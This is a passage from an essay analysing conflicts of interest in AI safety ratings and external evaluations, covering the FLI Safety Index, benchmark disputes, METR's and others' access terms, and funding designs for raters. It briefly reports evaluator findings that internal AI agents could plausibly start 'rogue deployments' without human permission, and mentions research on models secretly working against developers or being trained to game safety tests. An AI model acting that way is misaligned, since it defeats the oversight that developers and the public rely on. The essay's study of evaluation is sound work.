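Some organisations grade AI developers without being asked, much as U.S. News ranks hospitals, using public documents and models that anyone can try. Evaluators invited by a developer can see unreleased models and internal records, and in return the developer usually gets some say over what they publish. Several of the best-known invited evaluators take no fee, so their conflicts of interest come mostly from their need for access.

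### The AI Safety Index and the companies that did not answer

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Twice a year it publishes a scorecard of AI developers. The summer edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. FLI's staff collect the evidence, and seven outside experts assign letter grades in the domains they know. The overall score is the average of the domain scores.

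The experts choose their own weights for the indicators, and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential. A company therefore cannot recompute its grade the way a hospital can when its rating formula is published.

In April 2026 FLI sent each company a survey of 35 questions, and five companies answered.

| Company | Answered the survey | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ |
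| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F |

Every company that answered ranks above every company that did not, with averages of 1.83 and 0.58 respectively. There is a penalty for not answering, as readers might suspect after the Leapfrog case, but it seems to be small.

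Answering the survey is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If the experts weighted the ten equally, the difference between an F (0) and an A+ (4.3) on that indicator would change the overall score by 4.3 / (10 × 6), or about 0.07. That is enough to lift Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai, but it is a small part of the 1.25 gap between the two groups. The domain grades also suggest that the experts did not mark companies down much for not answering. Z.ai answered and got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI. In governance, where FLI uses the survey to ask about whistleblowing, Z.ai got an F and Alibaba Cloud a D−.

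A company can also miss out on credit for good practices that it has never made public. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. Its Index doesn't require experts to use any of the options Leapfrog had for handling missing data, so each expert can ignore a gap or count it against the company.

FLI also says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. So a company that answers may improve its grade with unchecked statements, which a silent company cannot do.

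xAI had answered the survey for earlier editions. This time it did not, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The survey may have had little to do with it, though, since FLI also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

A low score for not disclosing information is easier to defend when a rating measures disclosure. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers on what they reveal about their models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, describes what Anthropic has published about how it gathers training data. If a developer says nothing about its training data, a low mark for data transparency is accurate, but it is not evidence that the data were bad.

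### Donors, campaigns and the choice of experts

FLI is funded by donations. Its largest known gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, donated $10 million in 2015. FLI gave xAI an F, which is some evidence that an old gift does not secure a good grade.

A more serious concern is that FLI wants governments to restrict the development of very powerful AI, and bad grades help to make that case. FLI therefore has a reason to grade too harshly, whereas a rater that sells badges has a reason to grade too generously. Harsh grading could explain why no company got more than a C+, but so could poor safety practices.

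One indicator brings FLI's campaigning into its rating by recording whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that FLI organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with its grader about policy. Assuming equal weights as before, the effect is again at most about 0.07. If none of the nine companies has endorsed the statement, the indicator lowers all their grades slightly without changing their order.

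FLI says it chose its experts for their knowledge and their lack of conflicts of interest, presumably meaning financial conflicts. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Another, David Krueger, founded the organisation Evitable and describes the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans as "scandalous". They may well be right, and it would be hard to find people who know a lot about AI safety and have no opinion on it. But FLI could publish the individual grades, without names if necessary, so that readers can judge how much the results depend on the strictest experts.

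AI raters borrow from one another, so a second rater may not be an independent check on the Index. SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ranking of companies' safety frameworks, developed the indicators that FLI uses for that domain and gave FLI the underlying evidence, though FLI's experts did the scoring. If both organisations find a framework weak, their agreement is less convincing than agreement between two raters that each gathered their own evidence.

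FLI also grades companies on the independence of the evaluators they hire. In its December 2025 Index, FLI criticised Google DeepMind for paying its external evaluators. The payment is fair to point out, though it does not show that the evaluators went easy on the company. The 2026 survey asks for more detail, requiring companies to state each evaluator's financial and governance ties to them and whether the evaluator depends on them commercially.

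### Two disputes over benchmarks

Benchmark publishers rank AI models by what they can do. Artificial Analysis runs standard tests and sells subscriptions and private benchmarking. LMArena, now called Arena, shows people two anonymous answers to the same question and ranks models by their votes. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations, with AI developers among its intended customers. Both companies therefore have a conflict of interest much like that of QS, which sells consulting to the universities it ranks. The conflict alone does not show that sales have affected any model's rank, and the best-known complaint about LMArena concerned its rules for testing.

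*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Singh and colleagues, made that complaint in April 2025. It reported that LMArena had let some developers test many versions of a model privately and make public only the one they chose. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The paper also found that a few large developers received far more of the users' questions and votes than others, and could use them to train models to do well on the leaderboard.

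Private testing allows a developer to go ratings shopping with a single rater. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. In practice the versions differ, so some of the top version's lead is real. LMArena could remove the part due to luck by scoring the released model only on new votes.

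LMArena replied that the paper contained errors, that its policy on private testing was public, and that any developer could test privately. The last point is weakened by the fact that a small developer may not have 27 versions to test. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that LMArena ranks, so the critics had a conflict of interest too. Their most important claims, about the number of tests and the distribution of data, do not depend on their motives.

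The other dispute was about who pays for a test. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, far more than any earlier model. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known this.

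Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. It said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier, that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was holding back a set of problems that OpenAI could not see. A verbal promise is a weak safeguard, but a hidden set is a good one if it is large enough, because a model trained on the other problems should do noticeably worse on it. With 50 hidden problems and a true score of 25 per cent, the standard error is about 6 percentage points (the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 / 50), so the comparison would detect only a large advantage from that training.

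The dispute established that OpenAI had paid for a test of its own models and that readers of the results did not know. It left open whether OpenAI had trained on the problems. Paying for tests is fairly common. In mid-2024 Anthropic announced that it would fund outside developers to create benchmarks, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. Because that offer was public, readers at least know to check whether Anthropic funded a benchmark.

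### METR's money and what it needs from developers

METR, probably the most prominent of the hired evaluators, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use "significant free tokens", meaning developers let it run their models without charge.

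METR's rated share and conditional share, the measures used earlier for the invented hospital rater, are both zero. But much of its work requires developers' cooperation.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives an unusually open account of the consequences of relying on developers for access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. The companies could not block the public report, but METR let them redact information about themselves and mentioned the redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the project without METR telling anyone.

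Companies' right to withdraw without disclosure creates the same problem as ratings shopping. Readers know that four companies stayed, but cannot know whether a fifth took part and withdrew because it expected a poor result.

METR says that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of the project and some smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful evaluator would leave out such claims anyway, but if METR did not hold flattering claims to the same standard, the report would favour the companies even though every sentence in it was defensible.

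METR stands by its conclusions, which were somewhat uncomfortable for the companies. It found that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but that these would not have been hard to stop.

### Anthropic's power over METR's reports

METR has also reviewed several of the Risk Reports in which Anthropic assesses its own models. The terms became less restrictive during 2026.

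In May, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low. METR said the report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence.

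Anthropic had much more power over a review that appeared in October. It could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing, and its comments led only to small changes of wording and method. That is to its credit, but a right of veto makes every published review harder to interpret, because readers don't learn about any reviews that the developer blocked.

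On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A team from METR would get access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic could not veto the team's reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company provides the six evaluators with equipment and workspace, and can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

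The arrangement was soon tested by a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below two in the private version and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but said that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

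METR could say this because the new terms protected its verdict, but they did much less to protect the evidence behind it. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, saying that it could help other developers go faster. The reason is believable, since a rival would want to know which methods had worked. But without that evidence, outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion and have to trust it.

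Redaction can mislead readers even if a developer removes only genuine secrets. Suppose an evaluator has 20 pieces of evidence, 12 reassuring and 8 worrying. The worrying ones mostly concern new capabilities, which are also the most valuable secrets, so the developer removes 5 of them and only 2 of the reassuring ones. Readers see 13 pieces, of which 3 (23 per cent) are worrying, compared with 40 per cent in the full set.

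An evaluator can correct for redactions if it is allowed to publish its own conclusion and say that the missing evidence mattered. Under the November terms, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. These two rights are more useful to a reader than a promise that redactions will be few.

Some critics think that better terms cannot make METR independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

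The comparison with accountants is a good one, and METR's disclosure of the ties does not really answer it. The point about revocation is even stronger, because Anthropic could end METR's access after a report it disliked, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Ending access would bring Anthropic bad publicity, which gives it some reason not to. METR's public disagreements in May and November are evidence against the view that it merely approves what Anthropic writes. In both cases, though, it disputed the argument or the wording and accepted that the risk was low. This is what one would expect from an honest evaluator if the models were in fact low-risk, but also from an evaluator more willing to challenge details than conclusions.

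### OpenAI's four agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 that evaluators would be free to publish what they found. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two unnamed people, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

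The second idea might protect secrets, but it would be dangerous if it applied to whole organisations, because an evaluator that could work with only one developer would depend on that developer for all its inside access. METR now has agreements with both companies, so any such rule presumably applies to individual staff.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that.

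Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published its terms in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They take no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, an easy and useful disclosure that other evaluators could copy.

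The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. If that is right, the rule keeps some of the most important results from the public. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's management but not of OpenAI, will receive Transluce's full findings.

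Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

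The rule on employees has a reasonable purpose, because people repeat rumours and make mistakes. But asking an employee who knows about a problem is often the easiest way to find it, and the rule lets the company decide whether that employee's account becomes public. Apollo's right to report a refusal reduces this problem if Apollo can describe the subject well enough for readers to understand what is missing.

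Goodfire is the hardest of the four to regard as an evaluator. It studies the inner workings of models, and OpenAI says the main audience for its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence. But the possibility of another offer still gives them a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, and no rule about fees would remove that reason.

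### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

Anthropic pays one of its evaluators. In September 2026 it named the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator to work inside the company, testing its newest models and their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but neither existed yet.

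If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the firm would receive $200 million a year. That is about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so the firm as a whole could easily afford to lose it, but the partners who run the evaluation could not if their unit had few other clients. A client's share of the firm's total income can hide this dependence, just as an audit firm's group accounts hide how much one office relies on one client.

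The commercial relationship may matter more than the fee. Accenture has built part of its business around Anthropic's product, and a finding that the product was unsafe would be awkward for both companies. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement that an evaluator not depend on the company financially or operationally. However, a large firm has staff and procedures that small nonprofits lack, and a bad report from a business partner would be very persuasive.

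The table compares the terms that evaluators have accepted.

| Evaluator and developer | What the developer provides | What the developer controls | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, with four developers | Internal models and private information | Could leave in silence; could redact its own information | February to May 2026 |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Payment and inside access | No common standard yet for what evaluators may see or must report | September 2026 |
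| METR, at Anthropic (misalignment review) | An internal Risk Report | Could veto or redact; did neither | October 2026 |
| METR, at Anthropic (embedded team) | Employee-like access, equipment, workspace | No veto; can require some redactions | October 2026 |
| METR, at OpenAI | Models and records from one very large training run | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays | November 2026 |
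| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks' access, computing, devices | Same, and approves staff and bars results on internal-only models | November 2026 |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Four months' access, training records, computing | Same, and must confirm what employees say | November 2026 |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Access to the inner workings of models | Same, and its researchers are the main audience | November 2026 |

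### Evidence of bias

METR has described how access influenced its own work. It said which decisions its relationships had affected, though nobody can tell from this how different the report would otherwise have been. The redactions at Anthropic are also documented. For Accenture, Goodfire and the benchmark publishers that sell services to developers, the evidence shows a conflict of interest but does not show that it affected their work.

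*The Leaderboard Illusion* comes closest to measuring a distortion, but it covers rankings of ability. Safety grades are much harder to study. The AI Safety Index grades nine companies, far too few for the statistical test described earlier, and there is little to check its grades against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that a developer may have trained its models to do well on the tests. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

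Some smaller checks are possible even with so few companies. METR published its original review of Anthropic's February report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so anyone can see what changed after the developer responded. If every evaluator did this, researchers could count how often revisions favoured the developer. They could also ask someone with access to a full report and its redacted version to classify each deletion as reassuring, worrying or neutral. If worrying material was deleted much more often than the rest, the public version would be biased, whatever the reason for the deletions. OpenAI's safety committee will be able to make this comparison when it receives Transluce's report.

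## Designing the funding of an AI developer rating

Whoever sets up a rating of AI developers should first decide who pays for it, because that decision limits most later choices. The calculations below use a hypothetical rater that spends $3 million a year and grades nine companies, as many as the AI Safety Index grades.

### Why nine payers are too few

If the nine companies shared the cost equally, each would pay $333,333, and losing one would cost the rater 11 per cent of its income. The hypothetical hospital rater would lose 0.3 per cent of its income if one of 360 hospitals stopped buying a $10,000 badge licence.

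Suppose an accurate bad grade would make a payer leave for a year, while a scandal over a false grade would cost the rater a year's income. The rater then profits from a false grade unless the chance of detection is higher than the payer's share of its income. A 0.3 per cent chance is enough to deter the hospital rater, but deterring the AI rater takes more than 11 per cent. If experts grade by judgement, as they do for the AI Safety Index, outsiders can't recompute the grades, and the chance of detection could easily be below 11 per cent.

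The SEC's 10 per cent limit on a credit rating agency's income from one client, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), would rule out this arrangement. Each of the nine equal payers would exceed the limit, and it would take at least eleven to comply.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, says auditors should avoid relying on any one client. It notes that the usual limits of 10 or 15 per cent may be impractical with so few developers, and suggests that a higher limit may be needed or auditors could take on other clients. A higher limit would be easier to obey but would leave the auditor just as dependent. Taking on other clients is better, as long as the unit that audits the developers doesn't still depend on them for most of its work.

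The SEC made an exception to its own limit to give one agency time to expand beyond ratings of commercial mortgage securities, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Grants Temporary Exemption to Rating Agency from Conflicts of Interest Rule*. That agency could expand into other parts of the bond market, but an AI rater can't find more leading developers. The simplest solution is for the rater to take no money directly from the companies it grades.

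### Five ways to raise $3 million

The table shows how the invented rater might raise its whole budget from each source.

| Source | Payers (invented) | Income lost if the largest leaves | Who might want an inaccurate grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | 4 foundations, the largest giving $1.2 million | 40% | Donors with shares in a developer or a policy to promote |
| Business customers | 150 subscribers at $20,000 | 0.7% | Firms that already rely on one developer |
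| Insurers and investors | 20 subscribers at $150,000 | 5% | Investors with stakes in a developer; insurers that want to charge more |
| Levy on developers, paid into a pool | 9 developers at $333,333 | 11% if a developer stops paying; 100% if the pool drops the rater | Developers with influence over the pool |
| Public money | 1 agency | 100% | A government that wants to promote or punish a developer |

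Philanthropy is the easiest way to start, because a foundation can fund a free rating without waiting for customers. But a donor with shares in one developer gains if that developer's rivals get low grades. A donor who campaigns for regulation gains from low grades for every developer, while one who opposes regulation would prefer high grades. The rater can ask donors to declare such interests and to make grants that run for several years and give them no right to see drafts. A donor who dislikes a grade then has to wait until the grant is up for renewal to respond.

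Business customers have good reason to want accurate grades before they choose an AI supplier. But once a bank has built its systems on one developer's model, it may prefer to avoid a downgrade that it would have to explain to its regulator. Subscribers will also stop paying if they can get everything from a free table of grades, so the rater would have to sell them more detail. A price of $20,000 is plausible, since Leapfrog's data contracts in 2022 ran from $7,500 to more than $250,000.

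Brundage and colleagues think that payment by insurers deserves particular attention because insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. (Two contributors to the paper work for the AI Underwriting Company, which might gain from a larger role for insurers.) Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe a German precedent in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that inspected and insured steam boilers, and it grew into the inspection organisation TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie concede that AI is harder to insure because a failure could do damage worldwide, and they think insurers will need clear liability laws first.

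An insurer could also favour harsh grades that justify higher premiums, though competition between insurers would limit this. Investors are a riskier source of funding. The SEC's rules treat it as a conflict of interest when subscribers own investments that a rating could affect, as an investor with a stake in an AI developer would.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a levy on developers of perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The money would go into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimated the levy at $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025, so the smallest contribution would cover the invented rater's budget three times over. They argue that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support enough assessors, and that direct payment by developers risks making assessors depend on them, as Enron's auditor depended on Enron.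 The fund would also rotate assessors so that none worked with one company for too long.

Under a levy, no single developer can cut off a rater's funding, but the rater depends on the pool for its entire income. If the developers choose the people who run the pool, they still indirectly choose their assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society, although they also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to recruit the founding members and provide the initial money. If contributions are voluntary, a company can leave after a bad report, so a compulsory levy would be safer. Koivula works at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI. Both organisations rate developers and could apply to such a fund, though this potential conflict of interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

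Public money can pay for far more than $3 million of work. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But governments buy AI, want their own countries' companies to succeed and sometimes quarrel with particular developers. They also publish relatively little of what their testers find. A budget fixed by law for several years would protect a public rater better than an annual grant from a minister.

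Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these models, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. A mixture of funding sources seems safest for the invented rater. It might receive $300,000 from each of five foundations, $900,000 from 45 business subscribers and $600,000 from a public research agency. The agency would be the largest funder, providing 20 per cent of the total, and a reserve of $1.2 million could replace its money for two years. Forty-five subscribers could take years to find, so the rater would probably have to start on grants alone.

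A rater with a $3 million budget has perhaps 15 staff, and its director will spend much of the year raising money, so someone else should make the final decision on grades. Egan-Jones's settlement with the SEC over conflicts of interest barred its founder from helping to determine or monitor its credit ratings, according to the law firm Norris McLaughlin.

### Paying for mandatory audits in Illinois

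Illinois requires outside audits of AI developers and lets the developers pay their own auditors. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), this duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The Act broadly follows the AI laws of California and New York, but Skadden notes that only Illinois requires an independent audit.

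The auditor checks whether the developer follows the Act, including its own published safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's result. The auditor's report must name the staff who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest they have, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

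These rules prohibit the most obvious conflicts, such as shares in the developer or a bonus for a clean report. They don't stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked. Brundage and colleagues warn that the hope of future work can bias an auditor even if the fee is fixed, yet the Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer, and it doesn't require rotation. Nor does it define "financial interest". A consulting contract might count as one, but if the term covered every contract, it would also cover the audit fee, which the Act plainly allows.

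The fine for failing to get an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A thorough audit of a large developer could cost more, so some developers may be tempted to pay the fine.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected that the standard methods, qualified auditors and agreed rules of evidence for such audits don't yet exist, Tech Jack Solutions reported. The objection is reasonable, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI employ only a few hundred people full-time. But a legal duty to have an audit would create demand for auditors, and the Act allows more than a year for the supply to grow. A shortage might help independence at first, because an auditor with other developers waiting depends less on keeping any one client.

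Illinois could move towards a pool by extending an existing charge. The Act already makes each large developer pay a share of the state's cost of administering it. The legislature could add auditors' fees to that charge and let the state assign the auditors. Independent audits are also under consideration in a bipartisan discussion draft of a federal "Great American AI Act" (DLA Piper, 2026).

### Licensing the grade for advertising

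A developer with a good grade will want to advertise it, and a licence would let the rater charge for this and stop misleading claims. The main objection is that the licence would have so few possible buyers.

The scores in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index show how badge licences could create a conflict of interest, although the organisation behind the index is funded by donations. If a badge had required a score of 2.25, Anthropic and OpenAI could have bought one. If it had required 2.0, Google DeepMind, which scored 2.01, could have bought one too, and the rater's potential sales would have risen by half. The rater would have known exactly which company the lower threshold let in, so lowering it would have amounted to favouring that company, whereas a hospital rater that lowers its threshold doesn't much care which hospitals benefit.

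A rater that sells badges would also be tempted to add categories. With six domains and nine companies, it could sell a "best in governance" or "most improved" badge to nearly every company, including those with poor overall grades.

The rater can prevent misleading claims without charging for a licence. It can let anyone quote a grade if they give the date, the full scale and a link to the table. This would stop a company from calling itself the safest AI developer without mentioning that the best grade was a C+. The rater would lose some income, but that income would come from the companies it most needs to grade without pressure.

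### Selling advice, testing or data to developers

The case for selling advice is better. A safety rater presumably wants developers to become safer, and its staff may know how to help. Developers can also afford expensive tests that a small rater can't. But the evidence from India suggests that advisers rate their clients somewhat too highly, and in a field of nine companies each client would matter more to the rater.

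Nobody could reliably check whether selling testing to developers had biased the ratings. Suppose three of the nine developers buy testing for $200,000 each, which would supply 20 per cent of the rater's budget. Comparing the three clients with the six non-clients would reliably detect only a bias of about two standard deviations or more, far larger than any effect researchers have found elsewhere. A rater of thousands of hospitals might try selling a service and look for bias afterwards, but an AI rater would learn little from doing so and should refuse the money from the start.

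The rater can still give advice by publishing it for all nine companies at once. If it needs to test a model, it should pay for the test from its general budget and publish the result, whatever it is.

The same rule should apply to private data. A developer could use a detailed comparison with its rivals to find the cheapest way to raise its grade. Business customers could reasonably buy the comparison, but the rater should then give every graded company a free copy, because a developer could otherwise get the details from a customer.

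Free use of AI models is harder to refuse. AVERI, an auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, accepts model credits from developers but not cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Credits are less tempting than cash because they can't pay salaries. But if the tests would otherwise cost $300,000, the credits are worth a tenth of the hypothetical rater's budget, and a developer could withdraw them. The rater should budget to buy the access itself, and could use credits for extra tests.

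### Showing that a company refused to answer

Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index did not answer its latest survey. If a rater left out every company that didn't respond, it could lose nearly half of its table, probably including some of the worst performers. Giving those companies the lowest marks for everything the rater didn't know would repeat Leapfrog's mistake.

The approach suggested earlier for Leapfrog would work here too. The rater would grade all nine companies on the evidence it can get without their help, and show their survey answers, or their refusal to answer, separately. The grades would miss good practices that a company keeps private, but the company can fix that by publishing them.

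Before it sends the survey, the rater should publish the list of companies it has invited and its rule for missing answers. If it later changes the rule, it can apply the old and new versions to the same evidence and publish both results, so readers can see which companies' ratings changed because of the new rule.

### Which terms of access to accept

A rater that works only from public information needs no permission from developers. But Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely gives enough detail to support firm assurances about a system, or even to show whether someone softened or withheld bad findings. A rater that wants more detail has to negotiate with developers for access.

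Demand for such access is growing. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But some contracts give developers too much control. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and stated at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR was right to disclose this, and readers may have learned more than they would have without an evaluation. But a rater that compares companies shouldn't accept this condition, because a company that can approve what is published about it would tend to look better than one that can't.

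| Term | Acceptable version | Version to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | A fixed period to correct facts, with unresolved objections printed | Approval by the developer's staff |
| Redaction | Stated grounds, such as security, with a note on what is missing | Removal that the rater may not mention |
| Delay | A short maximum, written into the contract | As long as the developer wants |
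| Withdrawal | Possible, but the rater announces it | Possible in silence |
| Trade secrets | Inspection on the developer's premises, with limits on copying | Limits on what the rater may conclude |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful model for reporting redactions because METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, so a right to redact limits what readers learn even when the evaluator handles it well.

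The Illinois Act allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify each one as far as those concerns permit. But DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full audit report. It would be better if someone outside the company could compare the redacted report with the full one. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing full reports with regulators in some cases.

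Cotra would go further and make the evidence public, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. The argument is strong in a field without settled methods, where a second expert might read the same evidence differently. It is weaker for evidence that would help someone misuse a model. A rater that insists on publishing everything will also probably get little access.

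Access also makes companies harder to compare when only some of them grant it. If two of the nine give the rater access, it may find problems there that the other seven have too, and the two most open companies could get the worst grades. If those two can redact the findings, they may get the best grades. The rater can avoid both problems by basing its grades on tests and documents available for all nine and reporting separately what it learned from access. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

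### What to disclose

The rater should publish a list of every organisation that gave it money, with the amounts and dates. The list should include free credits, equipment and office space at their market price. American credit rating agencies already have to give the SEC a yearly list of the 20 issuers and subscribers that brought them the most revenue.

Staff interests are harder to manage, because many of the people who understand advanced AI used to work for a developer and still hold its shares. SEC rules bar an agency from rating a company if an analyst who helped decide the rating directly owns its securities. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, and that other team members disclose theirs. They acknowledge that a stricter rule could leave too few qualified people, and that shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly.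 A rater can be stricter than an auditor, since much of its work needs less technical knowledge. It could bar anyone with shares in any of the nine developers from grading all of them, because a shareholder in one gains when its rivals do badly.

Personal ties can also create conflicts of interest. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally count as conflicted after living with or dating someone at the audited company. A rater needn't publish details of its staff's private lives, but it should ask about such ties and about job offers from rated companies, and take conflicted staff off the grades affected. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, in either direction.

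The rater should publish its own policy positions and those of its main donors alongside its rating method. Readers can then judge whether an indicator measures safety or agreement with the rater's views.

### Warning signs

Readers can check for most of the signs below using only the dates of the rater's contracts and old copies of its website, which the Internet Archive often keeps.

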